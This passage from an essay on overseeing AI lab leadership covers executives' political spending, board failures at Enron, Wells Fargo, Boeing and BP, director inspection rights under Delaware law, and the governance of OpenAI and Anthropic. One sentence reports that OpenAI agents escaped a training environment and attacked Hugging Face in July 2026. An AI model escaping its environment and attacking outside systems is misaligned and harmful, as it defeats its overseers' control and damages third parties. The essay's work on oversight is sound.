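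Support for a bill needs the same scrutiny. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) backed a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, so the company clearly doesn't oppose all state regulation. But OpenAI also wrote that the bill builds on measures it had already advanced through its products, so complying may require little that OpenAI isn't already doing.

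### Political money

A large donation is better evidence of which policies a donor wants than a speech is, because it costs the donor money. In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported at the group's launch that it would align with David Sacks's pro-industry approach to regulation. Brockman and his wife each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic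 gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. That condition may achieve less than it seems to, since a gift that covers a group's other work can free up money for campaigns. Meta has funded its own super PACs since 2025.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future has since endorsed the RAISE Act, Transformer reported.

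Anthropic's spending matches its public position. That makes hypocrisy less likely but doesn't answer the regulatory capture objection, because a company seeking rules that hurt its competitors would spend money the same way. Brockman's spending is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it supports "thoughtful regulation" and "strong safety standards". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that he gave the money personally and that no outside group speaks for the company. This matters for judging the company's position, but much less for judging Brockman's, since he is its president regardless of who paid. Gizmodo reported that he has said he wants the technology to benefit everyone. He may well believe that state laws would get in the way. He also may not have chosen the campaign against Bores, since the network says its two managers make all such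 decisions.

Altman's largest donations in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600, so Brockman's donations are weak evidence about Altman. According to Stan, Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

How far OpenAI was involved remains disputed. It wrote in June 2026 that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". A month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, had told Transformer by text that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and he later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never given money to it or its affiliates, and OpenAI denied that it or the Brockmans had given to Leamer's group. OpenAI also said that Lehane was consulted during the network's setup but had no current role. Leamer may have meant Brockman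 when he said "OpenAI", or he may have known something that the official statements left out.

Public filings may not be enough to compare a lab's public statements with its lobbying. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. OpenAI wants outsiders to judge its policy views "by what we say and do publicly", but its directors can also ask for Lehane's messages to Leading the Future's managers and a list of every payment to political groups and their contractors.

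## How boards at Enron, Wells Fargo, Boeing and BP misread their executives

A director who obtains an executive's messages and payment records still has to compare them with other records and act on what they show. Boards in older industries have failed at each of these steps. Collapses, lawsuits and fatal accidents have made many of their companies' internal documents public, so outsiders can often tell what the directors heard, what was true, who knew the truth and what check would have revealed the difference.

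### Enron: warnings that directors excused

Enron, an energy-trading company, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its directors were experienced; Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. Senate staff interviewed 13 past and present directors and drew on more than a million pages of documents for the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

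In 1999 Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed to run private investment funds, known as LJM, that would buy assets from Enron and make other deals with it. He would profit from the funds while still working for Enron, the other party to each deal. Enron's code of conduct banned such arrangements unless the chief executive made an exception. Kenneth Lay made one and asked the board to ratify it, and over 16 months the board approved three LJM funds.

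The directors received the first proposal by fax three days before a one-hour conference call, in which they also considered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. Fastow evidently expected the board to approve the second fund, because the bank Merrill Lynch released the document for outside investors the day after the vote. One director, Robert Belfer, got a copy in the mail and threw it away unread. The document named two more Enron finance officers as principals of the fund and advertised the officers' inside access to Enron as a reason to invest.

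Most directors said the conflict of interest hadn't troubled them because Enron had controls. By October 2000 management was telling them that three senior executives approved every deal. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president and one of the three, later testified that he had no such duty. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer did review the deals, but only for procedure and risk, so nobody checked whether Enron got a fair price. A special committee of Enron's board, chaired by the law school dean William Powers, found at least 13 cases in which the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow.

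The audit committee reviewed the LJM deals once a year, for 15 to 30 minutes. In February 2000 it worked from a single sheet that described each of eight deals in ten words or fewer. Its members never asked for the approval forms, which usually ran to a few pages. Some forms lacked the required signatures and some deals had no form at all, so a director who had checked a handful at random might well have found these gaps. The next year's list included an entry for "Raptors I, II, III, IV", a group of complex deals meant to protect Enron's accounts from falling investments, but directors later insisted they had known of only three Raptors.

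Enron's board came closest to the truth in October 2000, when its finance committee wanted to know how much Fastow was making from LJM. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked Enron's pay officer for the outside income of all the top executives, without naming Fastow, because he didn't want to start gossip. He asked twice, didn't get the information and stopped asking. A year later, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow and asked him how much he had made. He said $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

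A direct question in 2000 might have failed, since Fastow also gave a false answer on that call about which other employees had profited. But the directors could have asked for LJM's October 2000 report to its own investors, and none did. In it, LJM claimed a 69% return, while Enron's management had told the finance committee that May to expect about 18% from the second fund. LJM did nearly all its business with Enron, so its profits came largely at Enron's expense.

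Outside experts helped less than they should have. Enron's auditor, Andersen, warned the audit committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting practices "push limits". Andersen's partners were blunter among themselves. One asked in an email how "any director in his or her right mind" could approve Fastow's plan, and the partner in charge of the Enron account agreed that it was a bad idea. In February 2001, 14 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. A week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures and would sign off. Jaedicke testified that Andersen usually expressed comfort even in sessions without management. The deal forms were therefore a better check for directors than the auditor's opinion.

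The directors blamed concealment. John Duncan, who had chaired the executive committee, told Congress that management had withheld key financial information and that more questions from the board wouldn't have prevented the collapse (CNN Money, *Enron board*, 2002). The Senate staff accepted that executives had sometimes misled the board, but concluded that much of what was wrong had been in the board's own papers. Powers's committee also blamed "inattentive oversight", among other causes (quoted in Salon, 2002). Its judgement carries some weight because the committee was part of the board it criticised, and one of its members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that recommended the second fund.

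### Wells Fargo: a count that left out most of the cases

Wells Fargo's retail bank put staff under such pressure to meet sales targets that some opened accounts customers hadn't authorised. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, 2017) traces how news of this reached the board. It is based on an investigation by four directors and an outside law firm, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

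After a newspaper exposed sales abuses at Wells Fargo in Los Angeles in December 2013, the board's risk committee began to follow the issue. Management said the problem was improving and, in February 2015, lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. In April, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, told the committee that 93% of branches scored "Acceptable" on the bank's sales-quality scorecard. In May, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the committee asked how many people across the retail bank had lost their jobs over sales abuses.

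At the meeting on 19 May, Wells Fargo's directors heard that 230 employees had been dismissed. The bank's Internal Investigations group had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, a total of 2,522, or about eleven times as many. The 230 came from a single inquiry that began in Southern California and later widened. It concerned staff who changed customers' telephone numbers, mainly to frustrate the bank's quality-control calls, and covered only those who had made at least 50 such changes in three months. The figure may have been accurate for that inquiry, but the directors left the meeting believing that it described the whole problem.

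The directors had nearly received the better figure. John Stumpf, the chief executive, had read an early draft of the presentation and said it should state how many people the bank had dismissed and what percentage of staff that was. The next draft said about 1%, but the figure was removed during a conference call between the retail bank and its lawyers. Everyone on the call who gave an interview said they couldn't remember why. The independent directors thought the retail bank's risk officer had most likely attacked the figure as unreliable, with Tolstedt's backing, although the head of Internal Investigations had defended it.

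A director could have found the gap by sending the slide to the head of Internal Investigations and asking whether it covered everybody. There was another warning sign in the bank's account data. Managers could argue about the definition of a sales abuse, but thousands of empty accounts were hard to explain away. Customers who want a new account usually put money in it, yet the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit had fallen from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

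Wells Fargo's directors were more suspicious than Enron's. They criticised the presentation at the time, and Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, came to believe that Tolstedt was deliberately misleading them. In December 2015 he and the lead independent director told Stumpf that Tolstedt could no longer lead the retail bank. But two months later the pay committee gave in to Stumpf, who wanted her treated like the other top executives, and she stayed in charge until the end of July 2016.

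As the board said in its report, it learned only from legal settlements that September that the bank had dismissed a total of about 5,300 people in just over five years. But its audit committee had received a written report in May listing 1,327 cases for 2014 and 960 for 2015, so some directors had reason for alarm four months earlier.

The report's obvious weakness is that the directors were investigating a failure that was partly their own. They admitted that they should have demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt, but Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had largely ignored the board's own role. Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, gave no interview, and the directors guessed that she had wanted freedom to fix the problem on her own terms. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to obstructing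 a bank examination. According to the US Justice Department, the memo for that May 2015 meeting, which left out the dismissal figures, also went to a federal regulator.

### Boeing: no route to the board

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because one faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

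Boeing shareholders sued the directors for failing in their legal duty to monitor the company. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed that claim to proceed. At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, so her opinion did not establish that they were true. It is still useful evidence, because the shareholders had obtained internal board records, and Zurn could reasonably infer that a subject missing from the minutes had not come up.

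On her account, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, the full board did not regularly discuss it, and management was not required to report on it regularly. The directors heard about production rates, costs and competition with Airbus, and they could have missed the danger even if everything they heard about those subjects was true.

Engineers and test pilots had the contrary evidence. In a simulator session years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Pierson was worried about manufacturing, not software, but Boeing had no regular way to get either warning to the board.

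It is harder to name a check that would have worked at Boeing than at Enron or Wells Fargo, where a director could have asked for a particular form or number. Before the first crash, Boeing's directors would have needed to ask someone who had flown the simulator which single failures could bring the new plane down. A safety committee with its own engineers might have asked this, but it might also have spent its meetings on something else.

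After the first crash, the directors had less excuse. Within about two weeks, newspapers reported that Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured the board that the plane was safe. The board didn't hold a call about the crash until more than three weeks after it, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to put off an internal investigation while the official ones continued, and a second plane crashed the next month. An engineer who didn't report to Muilenburg could have briefed the board between the two crashes.

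The directors argued that their audit committee oversaw risk in general, that safety came up in the course of other business, and that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane. Zurn answered that meeting a regulator's requirements does not relieve a board of its duty of oversight. The directors settled before trial in November 2021 without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

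### BP: accurate figures about the wrong danger

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel let BP check the facts but kept control of the conclusions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

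BP tracked personal safety, meaning injuries such as falls and cuts, and its injury rates had improved. Baker's panel was more concerned with process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic substances inside the pipes and tanks. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable (quoted by Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal). It found serious deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries.

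Injury rates can fall while the risk of an explosion rises, because different things cause them. Handrails and gloves reduce injuries, for example, but don't stop a corroded valve from failing. A few years without an explosion are also very weak evidence that a refinery is safe. A refinery with a 1% chance of a major explosion each year has a 95% chance of going five years without one. If the risk is 5% a year, the chance is still 77%, so five years without an explosion are only about 1.2 times as likely at the safer refinery. The panel warned that a long quiet period can itself make people complacent.

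People at the refinery knew more than the injury figures showed. Shortly before the explosion, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed the workforce and reported that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they might die that day. A board could have asked for counts of leaks, overdue equipment inspections and failed alarms, and for any survey of workers' fears. The CSB later called on BP to adopt new safety indicators and appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

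BP's next chief executive, Tony Hayward, took over in 2007 and promised to focus on safety "like a laser". On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had flown out that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Hours before the explosion, a pressure test had indicated that the well was not sealed, and the people in charge on the rig explained the reading away.

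The record doesn't establish that Hayward's promise was insincere. BP appointed a member of Baker's panel as an independent expert to report to the board on the company's progress, but his job was to monitor the five US refineries. This gave the board a good source of information about refineries, where the last disaster had happened, but the next one happened on a drilling rig. To test Hayward's promise, directors could have asked which of BP's operations could kill the most people and whether the board was getting equally independent reports on each.

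### Alcoa: a complaint from outside

Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa from 1987 to 1999, also promised to put safety first. At the 1996 annual meeting, Benedictine nuns who owned a few shares told him that fumes were making workers ill at an Alcoa plant in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico. O'Neill, who had high safety scores for the plant, denied it.

O'Neill then sent senior staff to Mexico to investigate, according to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012). Gas had built up in the plant and sickened workers. Local managers had improved the ventilation and the workers had recovered, but Robert Barton, the senior executive responsible for the business, had never reported the incident to headquarters. O'Neill dismissed him, although Barton was a longtime Alcoa employee who ran some of its most valuable joint ventures.

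The dismissal is much better evidence of O'Neill's real priority than his speeches are. He fired Barton, a successful executive, for keeping from him an incident that the plant had already fixed. However, the story has made O'Neill famous among managers, and much of it comes from people who admired him. The complaint also concerned a subordinate, whom O'Neill had the authority to investigate, and he had no reason to fear what he would find. A board that receives a complaint about its own chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, has to investigate the person who runs the company and controls most of its staff.

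O'Neill relied on the kind of safety figures that reassured BP, but his willingness to let a few small shareholders prove them incomplete protected Alcoa.

### Matching the check to the mistake

| Type of case | Company | A check for the same mistake at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that directors saw but excused | Enron | Ask for the last three launches that the safety review delayed or changed, with the signed forms |
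| A misleading figure | Wells Fargo | Get the number of security incidents from the team that logs them, and compare it with the board paper |
| No route to the board | Boeing | Search a year of minutes for any discussion of dangerous-capability tests |
| The wrong measure | BP | Ask which disaster each safety figure would warn about, and which disasters have no figure |
| Outside information acted on | Alcoa | When an outsider reports a danger, send someone to look before the company answers |

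A remedy for one of these mistakes can be useless against another. Boards under criticism often ask management for more reports. That might have helped Boeing's board, but Enron's directors already had reports they didn't follow up on. An audit of BP's injury statistics could have confirmed every number without making the refineries any safer.

The executives' priorities also differed. Fastow was enriching himself. Tolstedt seems to have been protecting a sales system that she believed in. John Browne, BP's chief executive at the time of the Texas City explosion, may simply have been focused on other issues. MarketWatch (2007) reported that Baker's panel criticised him for giving environmental issues more attention than refinery safety. If a lab's board discovers that a test was skipped, it knows that its information was bad, but it still has to find out whether the chief executive ordered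 the omission, tolerated it or never knew about it, because only some of those answers would justify replacing anyone.

### The problem of hindsight

Warning signs look clearer to people who know what happened next. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely to have followed from the events, even when it was false, and were largely unaware that being told it had influenced them.

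Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 how hindsight affects judgements of blame. They asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Another group saw the same evidence but was told that the flood had happened, and most of them called the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Directors who read about Enron are in the second group's position. Baker's panel acknowledged its own hindsight when it judged that more leadership from Browne would probably have made the refineries safer, beginning the passage that MarketWatch quoted with the words "In hindsight".

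Investigators write reports like these only after a failure, so we can't tell from four scandals how often a trusting board is wrong. Suppose 1,000 boards rely on a control they have never tested, and the control is broken at ten of them. Investigators would write ten reports, all describing directors who never tested the control, and nobody would write about the other 990 boards. A reader might conclude that an untested control is a sign of disaster, even though 99% of these boards came to no harm.

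Relying on what people wrote before the outcome was known partly guards against hindsight. Andersen's partner called Fastow's plan terrible in May 1999, a month before the board first approved it. Wells Fargo's risk committee asked for the full number of dismissals in May 2015, when the scandal was still mostly a local story. These people saw the problem without knowing how it would end, so the directors could have seen it too. Senate staff drew up their chart of red flags at Enron after the bankruptcy, and some of its entries, such as a falling share price, would have applied to plenty of healthy companies in 2001.

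A director deciding whether to run a check can also consider how much time it takes. Reading three approval forms takes an hour, so it is worth doing even if the control turns out to be sound 99 times in 100, though suspending a chief executive on the same evidence would be reckless.

### Where the comparison with AI labs is weak

Someone at Wells Fargo had the right number, but at a frontier lab there may be no right number, because even the researchers can't always tell what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it rewrote its safety framework. If a director goes around management to the people running the tests, they may honestly answer that they don't know, and a chief executive can then present that answer to the board as either reassuring or alarming.

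BP's directors could also have drawn on decades of refinery accident records. Engineers knew that leaks and overdue inspections tend to come before explosions. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a lab's board can't be confident that the small failures it counts are the kind that lead to catastrophe.

The executives in the older cases mostly played down the danger, whereas several lab leaders publicly warn about the risks of AI. Lab directors already know that the risk exists and have to judge what the leader will give up to reduce it. The older cases offer less guidance on that, since the investigators mainly wanted to establish who knew what. O'Neill's dismissal of Barton is the most relevant example because it shows a leader choosing between safety and something else he valued.

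Labs also move faster. Enron's board normally met five times a year, and its finance committee planned to review the LJM deals every quarter but completed only one review. When no report arrived in May 2001, Winokur assumed without checking that there had been no deals. A lab can finish training a model, use it in further research and release it to the public between two quarterly meetings, so a board that skipped one review could miss every important decision about that model.

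## Getting directors information the chief executive does not control

A director can usually inspect a company's records without the chief executive's permission. But asking for raw test results can look like an accusation, so polite directors put it off. If a board makes such requests routine, directors can ask without suspecting anything. What they can ask for depends on the law and on the company's own agreements. At several labs, a founder can replace the directors who ask.

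### What a director can demand

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, any director may inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. Each director holds this right individually, so one can use it even if all the others object. If the company refuses, the director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for a quick ruling, and the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. That would be hard to prove if the director wants to know whether safety tests finished before a launch.

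A court can attach conditions, such as confidentiality, to a director's right to inspect company records. The company can also withhold its lawyers' advice from a director who is openly in dispute with it, and directors who lose their seats lose the right. Even a quick lawsuit takes weeks, and a lab may test and release a model in that time. The right covers only records, so an engineer doesn't have to explain a graph, and if staff agreed to skip a test without writing it down, there is nothing to inspect.

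### When directors may rely on executives

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Boards could hardly function without this protection. But it also lets directors believe a reassuring presentation with little legal risk, and if they look for problems, they may find one that they then have to act on.

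The protection has a limit. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had approved it at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the merger agreement. Most companies have since changed their charters so that directors don't have to pay damages for mere carelessness. Still, a board that approves a powerful model after a short talk, without seeing a test report, makes much the same mistake.

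### The duty to monitor

Under Delaware case law that developed from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors also have a duty to find out about serious risks. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Anyone suing them has to show bad faith, which is difficult.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more specific. Blue Bell, an ice cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, that management had no obligation to report on it, and that the board did not regularly discuss it. Management gave the directors some favourable information about food safety, but important unfavourable reports never reached them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a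 company that made only ice cream, and did not accept regulatory compliance as a substitute for monitoring by the board. The judge in the Boeing case later applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety.

The directors of an AI lab could hardly argue that catastrophic risk is a side issue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, says the company's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But a board could probably satisfy the duty with a committee that meets every quarter and believes whatever the chief executive tells it. So although the duty gives a board good reason to have a safety committee, it is a much weaker reason to give that committee sources of information independent of the chief executive.

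In January 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its former global head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The judge reasoned that officers must gather information about the areas they run and report serious warnings upward. By that reasoning, a lab's head of security who learns that somebody has copied a model's weights must report it. However, that report will normally go to the chief executive, who then has to tell the board. The board should name in advance somebody else whom officers can contact if a warning is about the chief executive.

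### What shareholders can still see

Shareholders used section 220 to obtain the internal records behind the Boeing lawsuit, but Delaware narrowed their rights in March 2025. A shareholder now has to describe the purpose and the records precisely, and can normally get only formal documents, such as minutes, board papers and recent financial statements. To get anything else, including most emails, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary.

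An investor in a lab could therefore still discover that the board's minutes never mention dangerous-capability tests, but would struggle to find out what the chief executive knew about the results. That makes the minutes more important, so a director who raises a concern about a launch should ask the secretary to record both the concern and the answer.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

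The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, is also a Delaware corporation, and sections 220(d) and 141(e) apply to nonprofit directors too. It has no shareholders who could sue its directors, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The bigger difficulty is that foundation directors have a right to inspect the foundation's records, but a separate company holds the models and test results and employs the engineers. The directors' access to that company depends largely on agreements.

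The most important of these is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in October 2025 so that it could restructure. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, considered this rule the most important concession. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

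Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee and sits only on the foundation's board. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. This access is valuable, but it gives him the same information as the directors, so he won't see a failed test if management leaves it out of the board papers.

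Another clause might help him more. It requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its models, research and employees when the foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for two engineers for a month to repeat a test whose results looked too good. The clause reads more like a promise to support the foundation's work than a power to investigate the company, so the committee should get the company's written agreement to that use before it needs the engineers.

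The foundation's board might not want to start that dispute. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a one-year review by critics of the deal, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding a dispute between two organisations they serve. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, thinks the agreement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but said of these directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The agreement requires them to take annual training on their duties to each board. Just after OpenAI signed it, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the company had not answered a request for details about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

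The overlap has one advantage, because all nine directors on both boards can use section 220(d) to inspect the company's records. The two directors who serve only on the foundation's board are the most independent, but they have a weaker legal right to those records.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is the other foundation-only director. He joined in September 2026, serves on the safety committee and observes the company's board without a vote. The Delaware Department of Justice had required at least two such directors within a year (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline, amid an uproar over OpenAI's safety, and described the timing as looking like public relations. Christiano can ask awkward questions whatever the reason for his appointment, though the criticism of OpenAI's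 motives may be fair. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The committee has to hear about a release before it can stop it. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee receives the group's recommendation at the same time as Altman, it can object before the release is approved, instead of hearing from him afterwards and having to reverse a decision the company has already made, perhaps with customers waiting.

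Models can also be dangerous before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a training environment, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The memorandum also lets the committee review how OpenAI develops its models and require other safety measures. To use those powers, the committee needs to know what the company is running internally as well as what it plans to release.

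California's attorney general provides a further check through an agreement with OpenAI. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it if its structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

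### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Zinner (2026), citing the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Shareholders elect the other three, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of that vote. The founders can therefore choose three directors but not a majority on their own.

The trustees are not directors, so section 220(d) doesn't apply to them. Their rights come from a contract with Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes the terms. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can withhold it for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort that clearly outweighs the benefit.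 The right is broad, but it mainly helps trustees who already know what to ask for.

In April 2026, Anthropic updated its safety policy to require regular briefings for the trustees and let them approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Williams and Freund write that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report when the company justifies going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the danger rivals' models already create. This should at least bring the hardest cases to the trustees' attention. But Anthropic's staff write the report and prepare the briefings, so the trustees still need some way to check both.

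The trustees' best way may be through the four directors they appoint, who have full inspection rights, but this works only if the seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that one of the four seats was empty in early October 2026 because a director had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force then, before the company listed its shares, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei and the other two shareholder-elected directors could have prevailed over all the trust's appointees during those months. There is no sign that such a vote took place, but an overseer should check how many seats are filled as well as how many the prospectus lists.

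Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chairs the board. A chair usually shapes the agenda, so the independent directors need their own leader who can add items to it and call meetings without either Amodei.

It is less clear who could stop a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a university programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to leave such a release decision to the board. OpenAI's committee has a written power to halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them. This difference matters if the trustees learn of a launch only a few days beforehand.

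The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought it looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Ben Bernanke, the newest trustee Anthropic has announced, fits that description. As a former chair of the Federal Reserve, he knows a great deal about institutions in a crisis, but he would need technical help to tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

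Fortune reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a large enough majority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. Neither structure is clearly better for getting information. Anthropic's trustees are further from the decisions, but OpenAI's committee depends on a board that mostly serves the company too.

### Boards that a founder can replace

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect every director. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Elon Musk has long controlled most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traced some of Anthropic's design to these companies. The important difference is that Anthropic has a trust with power over its board, while at Meta only Zuckerberg has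 comparable power.

A founder-controlled board can still inspect records, hire advisers and dismiss the chief executive. But the founder can then elect new directors, who can reverse the dismissal. In 2018, CBS's directors tried to avoid this problem by approving new voting shares that would have cut their controlling shareholder's voting power from about 80% to about 17%. The shareholder had already changed the bylaws to block the plan, a judge refused to protect the directors in advance, and the two sides settled. Directors of a founder-controlled lab should assume they would have no more success.

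Directors can put pressure on the founder by resigning over a disagreement. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company generally has to disclose this within four business days. If the director writes a letter explaining why, the company has to publish that too. Investors and regulators could then read within days about a test that the company skipped. But a director can do this only once, and the board then loses the person who was most willing to object.

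Lawsuits can add some pressure on directors. In July 2025, current and former Meta directors, including Zuckerberg, settled a Delaware case on the second day of trial. Shareholders had accused them of failing to make the company obey a privacy agreement with regulators. The same year, Alphabet settled a suit over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Neither case concerned AI safety, but both show that a founder's voting majority doesn't remove directors' duty to monitor the company.

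The threat is weaker at SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set at up to 3%, before they can sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's size, 3% is worth tens of billions of dollars.

### A procedure for getting past the chief executive

Directors can get better information without changing who holds the votes. Most of the measures below need only a board resolution, and a chief executive who is sincere about safety loses little by supporting them.

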